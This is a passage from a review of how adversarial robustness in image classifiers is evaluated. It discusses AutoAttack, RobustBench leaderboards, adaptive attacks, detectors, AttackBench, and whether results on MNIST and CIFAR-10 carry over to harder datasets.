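In the example, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −400/800, which is again −0.5. The loss becomes positive only when the model gives a wrong label.

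The new loss, DLR, lowered accuracy more than APGD's new step rule did. Across 43 models with L∞ defences, average accuracy with the usual loss was 54.8% under the best version of PGD and 54.0% under APGD. With DLR, it was 50.5% and 48.5%, respectively.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- **APGD with the usual loss**, untargeted, for 100 steps.
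- **APGD with a targeted version of DLR**, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label, also with nine labels. It uses gradients but can work on some models that mask them.
- **Square Attack**, a random search that uses only the model's scores, limited to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same settings for all datasets, so the person running the test has nothing to tune.

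The table shows why they combined different attacks. It gives the percentage accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each of the four attacks alone and under all four attacks combined.

| Defence | Published | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled data | 62.5 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
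| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

FAB had no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that masks gradients on purpose, but the random search worked. Against adversarial interpolation, DLR succeeded where the usual loss failed. AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation's published score was six points higher than that of training with unlabelled data, but under AutoAttack it scored 23 points lower.

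Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from recent papers. AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than published for all but one of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested six randomised models, three of them at two budgets each, and found lower accuracy than published in all nine cases.

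These falls are good evidence that a fixed test was better than most designers' own tests. AutoAttack may still miss some adversarial examples, and Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test for new defences. It is still the usual choice in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable evaluation, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety of attacks.

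### The CIFAR-10 record

The table tracks the highest score on RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard at 8/255. The maintainers added the models from 2018 and 2019 later. Each model's score is the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width.

| Year | Main change | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
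| 2019 | Unlabelled data | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, better training settings | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Altered copies of training images | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Better synthetic images, revised network | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Network and data sizes chosen with scaling laws | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

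The record for robust accuracy rose by 15 points in the first year and by 14 over the next five years. Clean accuracy also rose, so the field did not sacrifice it for robustness during this period.

Data accounts for much of the progress. The team that set the 2020 record also trained a WideResNet-70-16 without extra images, which reached 57.14% accuracy under attack and 85.29% on clean images. With the extra images, robustness was 8.7 points higher and clean accuracy 5.8 points higher. The leaderboard marks models that used extra real data, but it does not count synthetic images as extra. For example, the method with 60.73% and "no extra data" in the first comparison of leaderboard scores was trained on a million synthetic images.

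*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the source of the 2024 record, tried to predict how much further this approach could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss under attack to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. In the fitted formula, B and E both depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

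The formula suggested that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the same computing budget as an earlier leading model. Their network had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and was trained on more images, and it scored 71.59% instead of 70.69%. The formula therefore correctly predicted a new result as well as describing past ones.

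Its long-range forecast is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human performance, about 90%, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind the record, and would take 25,000 of the fast processors of 2024 about 3,000 years. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments and assumes the training methods of the time, which better algorithms could replace. It is a good argument that more computing power alone would not have solved the problem.

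According to Bunzel, the newest model on any of the four leaderboards as of July 2026 dated from 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

### Can people overfit to a fixed attack?

When a benchmark's attacks are public, a designer can produce a defence that resists only those attacks, perhaps without intending to. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, seems to be an example. It modifies a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their average. RobustBench lists it as an addition to two earlier CIFAR-10 record-holders, and has a third example on its CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The adaptive attack on MeanSparse combined APGD with BPDA, which replaces a troublesome step with a smooth one when computing gradients.

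| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse improved all three networks under AutoAttack, but under the adaptive attack they all did slightly worse with it than without it. The leaderboards rank models by the lowest known accuracy, so MeanSparse lost first place on both datasets. A reader who looks only at the AutoAttack column would still put it first, as Bunzel does.

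RobustBench has a warning for such cases, based on hardness inversion, in which a weaker attack succeeds where stronger ones failed. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run, AutoAttack reports that its result may be unreliable. The warning worked for k-Winners-Take-All and SODEF but did not appear for MeanSparse. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All from 18.5% to 7.4%, and an outside attack reduced that of SODEF, a defence with a layer based on differential equations, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

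Only five of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the L∞ leaderboard have a lowest known accuracy more than 0.2 points below their AutoAttack score. This supports the designers' claim that the test is accurate for most admissible models. But the count includes only weaknesses that someone has looked for and reported. Four of the five models are also among the top sixteen, where an error of two points can change which model ranks first.

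Researchers disagree about how far a standard test can replace adaptive evaluations, in which attacks are tailored to each defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, who defeated thirteen defences in 2020, pointed out that no single strategy would have broken them all. According to RobustBench's home page, adaptive evaluations take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition", but are mostly unnecessary if the rules exclude the models that need them. RobustBench still welcomes adaptive attacks and calls the two approaches complementary.

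Both sides therefore accept that someone should run adaptive attacks on some models. A sensible approach is to use AutoAttack to reject weak defences quickly and require an adaptive attack before accepting a new record or a lead of a point or two. The k-Winners-Take-All result, even at 18.5%, would have been enough to reject that defence, but the MeanSparse results were misleading until someone designed an attack for MeanSparse.

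Other options fall between the two. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose the combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein chose by hand. AI systems that write an attack for each defence, the skill AutoAdvExBench measures, could eventually make adaptive testing practical for every entry.

### Defences that the rules exclude

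The three exclusions could keep a good idea off the leaderboard. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examines nine defences that run an optimisation while classifying an image. Some adjust the image before passing it to a network, and others adjust the network itself. The table shows five of them on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy of the same network without the defence.

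| Defence | Time per image | Published | Re-measured | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Adjusts the image with a hand-designed objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purifies the image with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image with the help of other images | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Adjusts the image with a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

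All nine published scores were too high. Four of the defences weakened an already robust network, and the others added little robustness for a large increase in computation. The purifier in the third row gave an undefended network real robustness, but much less than ordinary adversarial training does.

One error came from using AutoAttack for an unsuitable purpose, computing adversarial examples on the original network to test the one defended by SODEF. AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when it finds no adversarial example, and the original network was already fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. With properly altered images, SODEF's measured accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%.

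This is a strong reply to the complaint that the leaderboard was ignoring better defences of this kind in 2022. Better ones may have appeared since, and Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising. They acknowledge that the restrictions may hold back useful work. Croce and Hein also helped to design RobustBench, but anyone can check the attacks, so their involvement matters less than it would if they were only giving an opinion.

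Excluding random models is harder to justify on these grounds. Randomised smoothing makes random predictions, but its certificates are proofs that hold with a chosen probability whatever the attack. The rules exclude it because the standard attacks can't test it properly, not because its robustness is doubtful.

### One norm and one budget

More than half of the 186 models Bunzel counted are on one leaderboard, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞. A researcher who wants a high rank there has little reason to care about other perturbations. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from that leaderboard against several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. The same problem arises with budgets. In the curves Scionis and colleagues measured, many models changed rank when the budget changed.

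The designers agree that robustness to small changes in one norm is not enough, and warn that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. They justify focusing on it mainly because researchers study it most, and they list uses besides security. For instance, models with this kind of robustness can be better starting points for new tasks, and their decisions can be easier to interpret. On CIFAR-10, models with higher robust accuracy also tended to do better on corrupted images and on images from other sources.

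That correlation makes the score more informative than the objection suggests, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models to defend against a particular attacker. In 2021 the designers named sparse changes, combinations of norms and attacks unseen in training as candidates for new leaderboards. Five years later, Bunzel still found the same four attack leaderboards.

### Is AutoAttack unrealistically strong?

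In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that a simple program can detect it. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to break an image into wave patterns and records the strength of each. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to separate attacked images from clean ones.

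They count an attack as successful only if it both fools the network and escapes the detector:

success under defence = success rate × share of attacked images the detector misses.

They tested an undefended WideResNet-28-10. The figures below are for a random forest that sees only the images, not the network's internal features.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the network | Also escapes the detector |
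|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 100% | 42.7% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both look for the smallest change that fools the model, while PGD and APGD may use the whole budget. On ImageNet pictures, AutoAttack became easier to detect as the resolution rose. It escaped the detector on 11.0% of 32 × 32-pixel images and 4.3% of 64 × 64-pixel images. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark exaggerates the threat, and that results on small images may not apply to larger ones.

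The experiment shows that AutoAttack's standard output is easy to recognise, but this is weak evidence against the benchmark. None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. Several detectors that caught standard attacks, including the one in "The Odds are Odd", have failed against attacks designed for them. The network was also undefended, so tiny changes were enough to fool it. Fooling a robust model takes larger changes, which might make the minimum-change attacks easier to detect too.

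A benchmark uses attacks to find out whether a model makes mistakes inside the ball, so the evaluator does not need to avoid detection. The objection is more relevant to an operator who plans to use a detector, because they need to test the model and detector together, with attacks adapted to both.

AutoAttack can also be too strong to distinguish between ordinary models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many qualities of image classifiers, used weaker attacks because AutoAttack brought nearly all models without robust training below 10% accuracy. Two training set-ups seemed to improve robustness under the weaker attacks but not under AutoAttack, though the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller perturbation budget would separate such models better than a weaker attack, which may miss mistakes that a stronger attack would find.

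### AttackBench

The quality of a shared test depends on its attacks, but papers that propose new attacks compare them as inconsistently as papers on defences once compared defences. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that ranks attacks.

AttackBench runs each model inside a program that counts forward and backward passes. When an attack reaches its limit, the program stops it and keeps the smallest successful change found so far. Many attack libraries return only the last change, even if an earlier one was better. From the smallest changes, AttackBench computes a curve of accuracy against perturbation budget for each attack, and another for an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest change any tested attack found for each image.

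An attack's score on one model, called local optimality, is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best curve),

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10/255, so ρ·ε₀ is 9/255. If the area is 3/255 for the best curve and 4.5/255 for the attack, the score is 4.5/6, or 75%. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ scores 0%. The final ranking uses the average over all models.

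Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The few attacks that did consistently well were σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD, which makes up half of AutoAttack. APGD needed more computation than PDPGD, particularly on ImageNet.

The choice of software could matter as much as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues reported in 2025 that APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the loss function. They also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A designer who picked the wrong library could therefore run a well-known attack and still greatly overestimate a model's robustness. This is a strong practical reason for a benchmark to supply the attack code along with the rules.

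AttackBench compares attacks only with the best result found so far, so an attack that scores 100% may still miss the true minimum. It also ranks only gradient-based attacks, although the gradient-free Square Attack was the most effective part of AutoAttack against k-Winners-Take-All.

### VanillaBench

RobustBench lists clean accuracy, but not how accurate each model would have been without robust training. In July 2026, Bunzel's VanillaBench added this comparison for all 186 models by subtracting the accuracy of an ordinary, or "vanilla", model from each robust model's clean accuracy. The vanilla model can be the best published, the median, the best from the same year, or one with the same or a similar architecture.

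The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Leaderboard | Best ordinary model | Gap to the best | Gap, same or similar architecture | Gap, same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 99.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 99.5% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 96.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 91.0% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Bunzel concludes that robust models lose much more accuracy than individual papers suggest. The gap to the best model is relevant to a company that could use any classifier, but it exaggerates the loss from robust training, because the best ordinary models often have different architectures and far more training data. The last column isolates that loss better, but it covers only 90 models, and their ordinary accuracies come from published sources with different training methods.

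These averages also include models from as early as 2018, and the loss of clean accuracy has since shrunk. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest AutoAttack scores average 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.5% for all 98. The smallest gap to the best ordinary model on that leaderboard is 4.3 points, for a system that combines two networks, one of them robust.

The 2024 record-holder's clean accuracy is 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training, since the record-holder is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images, which might have improved an ordinary network too. But someone choosing between these two models would lose only 1.1 points by taking the robust one. By Goodfellow's formula for a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the robust model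 is the better choice once attackers supply more than about 1.5% of the inputs, compared with about 15% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Both figures assume the attackers stay within the L∞ budget of 8/255.

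## Whether results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 carry over to realistic tasks

RobustBench relies heavily on CIFAR-10, and many older defences were tested only on MNIST. No one needs to protect an MNIST or CIFAR-10 classifier from attack in practice. Researchers use these datasets because the experiments take little compute, and they hope that defences that work on them will also work on realistic tasks.

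Results on MNIST can mislead in three ways. A defence that works on MNIST may fail on harder data, a trick may look good on MNIST but work on no other dataset, or the ranking of defences may change from one dataset to another. All three have happened, but there is much less evidence about moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet than from MNIST to CIFAR-10.

### Detectors that worked only on MNIST

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial examples. The detectors came from the first seven papers on the subject, so they were not chosen for their weaknesses. The table shows how four kinds of detector did against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them.

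| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class or second network trained on attacked images | Caught 98% or more | Caught 70%, but rejected 40% of clean images |
| Statistics of the pixel values | Clear difference between clean and attacked images | No detectable difference |
| Distance from training images inside the network (kernel density) | Caught the attack | Rated the attacked image as more normal than the original in 80% of cases |
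| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network (dropout) | Caught 75% | Caught 95% |

The detector based on pixel statistics worked because MNIST digits have a blank margin. It uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Its designers, Hendrycks and Gimpel, had noticed that the last patterns contribute unusually heavily to adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST these patterns describe little except the border pixels, which are almost always black. The last 74 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. The detector picks up ordinary attacks because they turn some border pixels slightly grey. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone, and photographs have no such border.

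MNIST is also so easy that a defence can use a kind of network that would do badly on photographs. One of the ten methods kept only the most important patterns of each digit, so it had to use a network without convolutions, the layers that make use of an image's layout. Keeping 25 patterns instead of all 784 nearly tripled the average change needed to fool this network. But almost any ordinary convolutional network was harder to fool, even with no defence.

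Dropout, the exception in the table, caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so a test on MNIST alone would have underestimated it. This detector runs the network many times with different units switched off and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. When the attack was designed for this detector, the average L2 change it needed rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. People still could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images.

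Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors with attacks designed for each one, so none was secure even on MNIST. Defences that their designers had tested only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10: the classifier was inaccurate, the defence missed even the one-step attack, or it was easier to get past than the other defences. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to use several datasets. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time and expected that better defences might one day require ImageNet.

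### Black and white pixels

Rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 stops most L∞ attacks. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push a pixel across the 0.5 threshold only if its value is between 0.2 and 0.8, and few MNIST pixels fall in that range.

In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared this trick with Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, the leading defence of the time. They attacked each model in many ways and recorded the smallest change that fooled it on each image. The median of these changes is the size needed to fool the model on half of the test images. For L0, size means the number of pixels changed.

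| Model | Clean accuracy | L∞ median | Accuracy at L∞ 0.3 | L2 median | L0 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0.08 | 0% | 1.1 | 9 |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 0.34 | 64% | 0.9 | 11 |
| PGD-trained network | 98.8% | 0.34 | 88% | 1.4 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 | 8% | 2.3 | 22 |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 0.44 | 77% | 1.3 | 36 |

Schott and colleagues conclude that the PGD-trained network does not do much better than rounding. The two have the same median, 0.34, but at 0.3, the budget it was trained for, the PGD-trained network leads by 24 points. That lead depends on the budget, and at 0.35 the network would have fallen well behind ABS with rounding.

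Under the other norms, the PGD-trained network looks much weaker. An attacker who can change pixels by any amount needs to change only four to fool it on half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues had measured a median L2 distance of more than 5, but an attack that uses only the model's predictions, not its gradients, reduced this to 1.4. The gap is consistent with the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh found in similar networks, which had learned through adversarial training to ignore faint pixels, apparently by a form of rounding.

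ABS (analysis by synthesis) was the group's own defence. It trains a separate image generator for each digit. To classify an image, it searches each generator for the best match and picks the digit that explains the image best. Many of the changes that fool ABS also make the digit ambiguous to people, who see something between two digits. If the search finds the best match, ABS's answer provably cannot change within a certain L2 distance of the original image, which averages about 0.69.

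Yet ABS, the most L2-robust model in the MNIST comparison, classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in a preliminary experiment, so it was of little use on harder data even without an attack. Its developers suggest that better generators could help, but note that using one generator per class is also inefficient for datasets with many classes.

Two attacks by Gilmer and colleagues show how little the PGD-trained network had learned about reading digits. The background attack already mentioned changes only pixels more than two steps from a bright one, and it fooled the network on every image. The other attack draws a straight line across the image at a random angle. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network and tries new lines until the network makes a mistake, which took a median of six attempts.

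Both attacks change the image by far more than the budget allows, so neither contradicts the published score. The changes in the background attack are so large that a norm ball of that size would contain images of other digits. Networks trained against L∞ changes on photographs also fail on other kinds of change, so these two results are better evidence of the limits of norm balls than of a peculiarity of MNIST.

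### Changing the pixel values but not the picture

If MNIST is easy to defend because its pixels are nearly all black or white, then greyer digits should be harder to defend, and CIFAR-10 should be easier to defend with more extreme colours. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested both predictions in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*.

To make MNIST greyer, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept whichever was brighter, the average or the original. This puts a grey halo around each stroke. To push CIFAR-10 colours towards the extremes, they replaced each value x with

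sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2,

where p is the saturation level. At p = 2 nothing changes. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16, and as p grows without limit, every value becomes 0 or 1. At p = 1 the values move towards the middle instead.

For each variant, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another against PGD, then tested both on images from that variant. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent.

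| Images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, averaged over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, averaged over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
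| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, every value 0 or 1 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Ordinary training was only 2 points less accurate on the p = 16 version of CIFAR-10 than on the original, while accuracy under attack was 36 points higher. The objects are recognisable in both versions.

These figures come from PGD with 10 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, so some of them may be too high, but simple reasoning is enough to confirm the extreme cases. If every value is 0 or 1, a model that starts by rounding its input undoes any change smaller than 0.5, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. The ordinary network with 80.3% clean accuracy would then have 80.3% robust accuracy without adversarial training, which is higher than the 2024 record-holder's 73.71% on normal CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, Ding and colleagues also used a certification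 method designed for a budget of 0.3, and reached a certified accuracy of 97.0% on black-and-white digits but only 62.3% on the originals.

They ruled out two possible causes. The first was that a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker much less room, but letting the attack go beyond this range hardly changed the results. The second was that saturation moves the classes further apart. When they reduced the contrast of black-and-white MNIST until its classes were as close together as those of the 5 × 5 version, accuracy under attack was still 98.5%, compared with 89.6% for that version. Larger networks and more training data did not close the gap on MNIST either.

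Rounding probably explains the low-contrast result. After shrinking, the two pixel values are about 0.1 and 0.9, so a change of 0.3 still cannot move either past 0.5. Averaging, however, creates grey pixels close to that threshold. The outcome seems to depend on how many pixel values are close enough for the change to push them across a point where the network has to tell light from dark.

A small theoretical example shows that such differences cannot be inferred from clean accuracy. Suppose an input consists of d random numbers between 0 and 1. One rule gives label 1 if the first number exceeds 1/2, and another gives label 1 if the average of all the numbers does. Each rule has a perfect classifier, but an attacker with budget ε can change the classifier's answer on a share 2ε of inputs under the first rule and at least 1 − 1/(4dε²) under the second. With 3,072 numbers and a budget of 8/255,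 these shares are 6% and at least 91%. They measure corrupted-instance risk. Error-region risk is zero for both classifiers, because the correct label changes whenever the answer does. In the image experiments, the correct labels stay the same, so error-region risk is not automatically zero.

Differences like these can arise by accident. Ding and colleagues made CIFAR-10 images brighter or darker, as a different camera setting would, and retrained the networks. Clean accuracy after ordinary training hardly changed, but accuracy under attack varied widely. A robustness score therefore depends partly on how the pictures were taken and processed.

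Replacing MNIST with a harder dataset is not enough either, because a dataset can be harder to classify but much easier to defend. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes. Ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy on it, and PGD training reached 81.2% on clean images and 65.3% under attack. Reducing the pictures to outlines made the task harder, lowering the accuracy of ordinary training to 88.3%. But PGD training then reached 87.2% on clean images and 86.6% under attack.

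### Whether defences keep their order

Two of the ten detectors, kernel density and dropout, ranked in opposite order on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, kernel density was slightly harder to evade, requiring an average L2 change of 3.81 compared with 3.68 for dropout. On CIFAR-10, kernel density was useless and dropout was the best of the ten.

Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet is harder. The datasets have different labels, so no trained model can appear on both of RobustBench's leaderboards, and one can only compare methods. The leaderboards show that adversarial training works on both datasets. Robust models lose about 8 points of clean accuracy on either dataset compared with ordinary models of the same architecture, but the ImageNet attacker has only half the perturbation budget. This suggests that adversarial training would lose more clean accuracy on ImageNet if the budgets were equal.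 The leaderboards do not show whether a method that leads by a few points on CIFAR-10 would also lead on ImageNet.

Some methods may not carry over just because they need too much data and computation. The method that held the CIFAR-10 record in 2024 used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real one. The same ratio on ImageNet would require 7.7 billion synthetic images, each with 49 times as many pixels.

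The most direct recent evidence on rankings comes from backdoor attacks. In these, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, usually by adding a small pattern called a trigger to some training images and giving them a label the attacker chooses. The finished model treats ordinary images normally but returns the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. Adversarial examples instead exploit mistakes in a model that nobody has tampered with. Defences against backdoors clean the training data, change the training or repair the model afterwards, so results about them apply to norm-ball defences only by analogy.

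In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences published since 2018. About 73% of them had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The team then tested 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four network architectures. On MNIST, a defence called PDB did best, with about 99% clean accuracy and an attack success rate below 10%. The table shows results for PDB and two other defences on the harder datasets. The CIFAR-100 ranges cover attacks that altered between 0.5% and 20% of the training images.

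| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | 61–65% | 21–37% | Did not finish in ten hours |
| NAD | 62–65% | 21–33% | Clean accuracy collapsed |
| Metasift | 9–13% | 8–68% | Clean accuracy 66–80%, attack success at most 1% |

Metasift ruined the model on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet. A researcher who screened methods on CIFAR-100 before running expensive ImageNet tests would have discarded it.

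Part of this reversal may come from the settings. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack's success rate also varied widely for more than half of the defences. The results are therefore good evidence that published settings do not carry over between datasets, but weaker evidence that the underlying ideas do not.

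Measuring consistency across datasets can mislead. The team calculated how far each defence's attack success rate strayed from its own average over the three datasets, so a score near zero indicates consistency. Three defences scored close to zero. Two of them had reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet to almost nothing, and a model that recognises nothing does not respond to the trigger either. The third, PDB, had no ImageNet results.

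### Whether CIFAR-10 is a toy dataset

CIFAR-10 is a toy dataset in the sense that people use it because it is small and takes little compute to train on. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, each with 49 times as many pixel values, so one pass through its training set involves roughly 1,250 times as much data.

Small images can also exaggerate some threats. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image and a fifty-thousandth of a typical ImageNet input. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of attacks that change one or very few pixels. It notes that models are more vulnerable to these attacks at low resolution, where each pixel carries more meaning, and lists "overuse of toy benchmarks" among the field's gaps.

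CIFAR-10 is hard to defend, however. The best models are still well short of human accuracy under attack, and rounding pixel values does not protect them, because the colours in photographs take all the values between the extremes. CIFAR-10 therefore lacks the flaw that made MNIST results misleading. It is a serious test of a defence, but passing it shows only that the defence works on tiny pictures from ten clearly different classes.

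ImageNet removes some of these limits, but it is still a collection of photographs with one correct label each, and nobody gains anything by fooling a model that sorts them. Detecting pirated broadcasts on a website, or detecting malware, involves different data and a different attacker, and no leaderboard measures whether results on ImageNet carry over to these tasks.

### What small datasets are good for

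Small datasets require little computation, so researchers can use them for experiments that would otherwise be impractical. Ding's group trained dozens of networks from scratch to isolate the effect of pixel values. The backdoor comparison took more than 170 days of computing time, and many of its ImageNet runs hit the time limit or ran out of memory.

A failure on small datasets can also make a larger test unnecessary. Li and Li's detector, one of the ten, was originally tested on ImageNet, where its first stage caught 80% of attacks and rejected no clean images. Carlini and Wagner tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a stronger attack. On MNIST, the first stage caught 62% of attacks and rejected 37% of clean images, and the complete detector rejected 92% of clean images. The results on CIFAR-10 were even worse. Earlier work had found ImageNet classifiers easier to attack, so the detector's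 designers would need a reason to expect better results there, although these tests do not strictly prove that it fails on ImageNet.

Dropout and Metasift show that such a reason sometimes exists. Failure on MNIST is stronger evidence against a defence meant to work on any kind of image than against one that needs large, varied data. Success on MNIST is weak evidence for a defence unless the test rules out tricks such as rounding.

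MNIST can still be a demanding test if the attacker has more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues write that a method able to withstand any change that leaves the digit readable would be exciting even on MNIST. Schott and colleagues would not call MNIST solved until a model has at least 99% clean accuracy and is fooled only by changes that also make the digit ambiguous to people. By that standard they considered it unsolved in 2018, although people had long dismissed it as too easy.

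Small networks also make it possible to measure exactly how much an attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which nobody can check directly for a large network. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) computed exact distances for small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared them with the best result of seven ordinary attacks. On average, the best result overestimated the distance by between 2.04% and 4.65%. The error was so regular that one could closely predict the true distance from the attacks' result.

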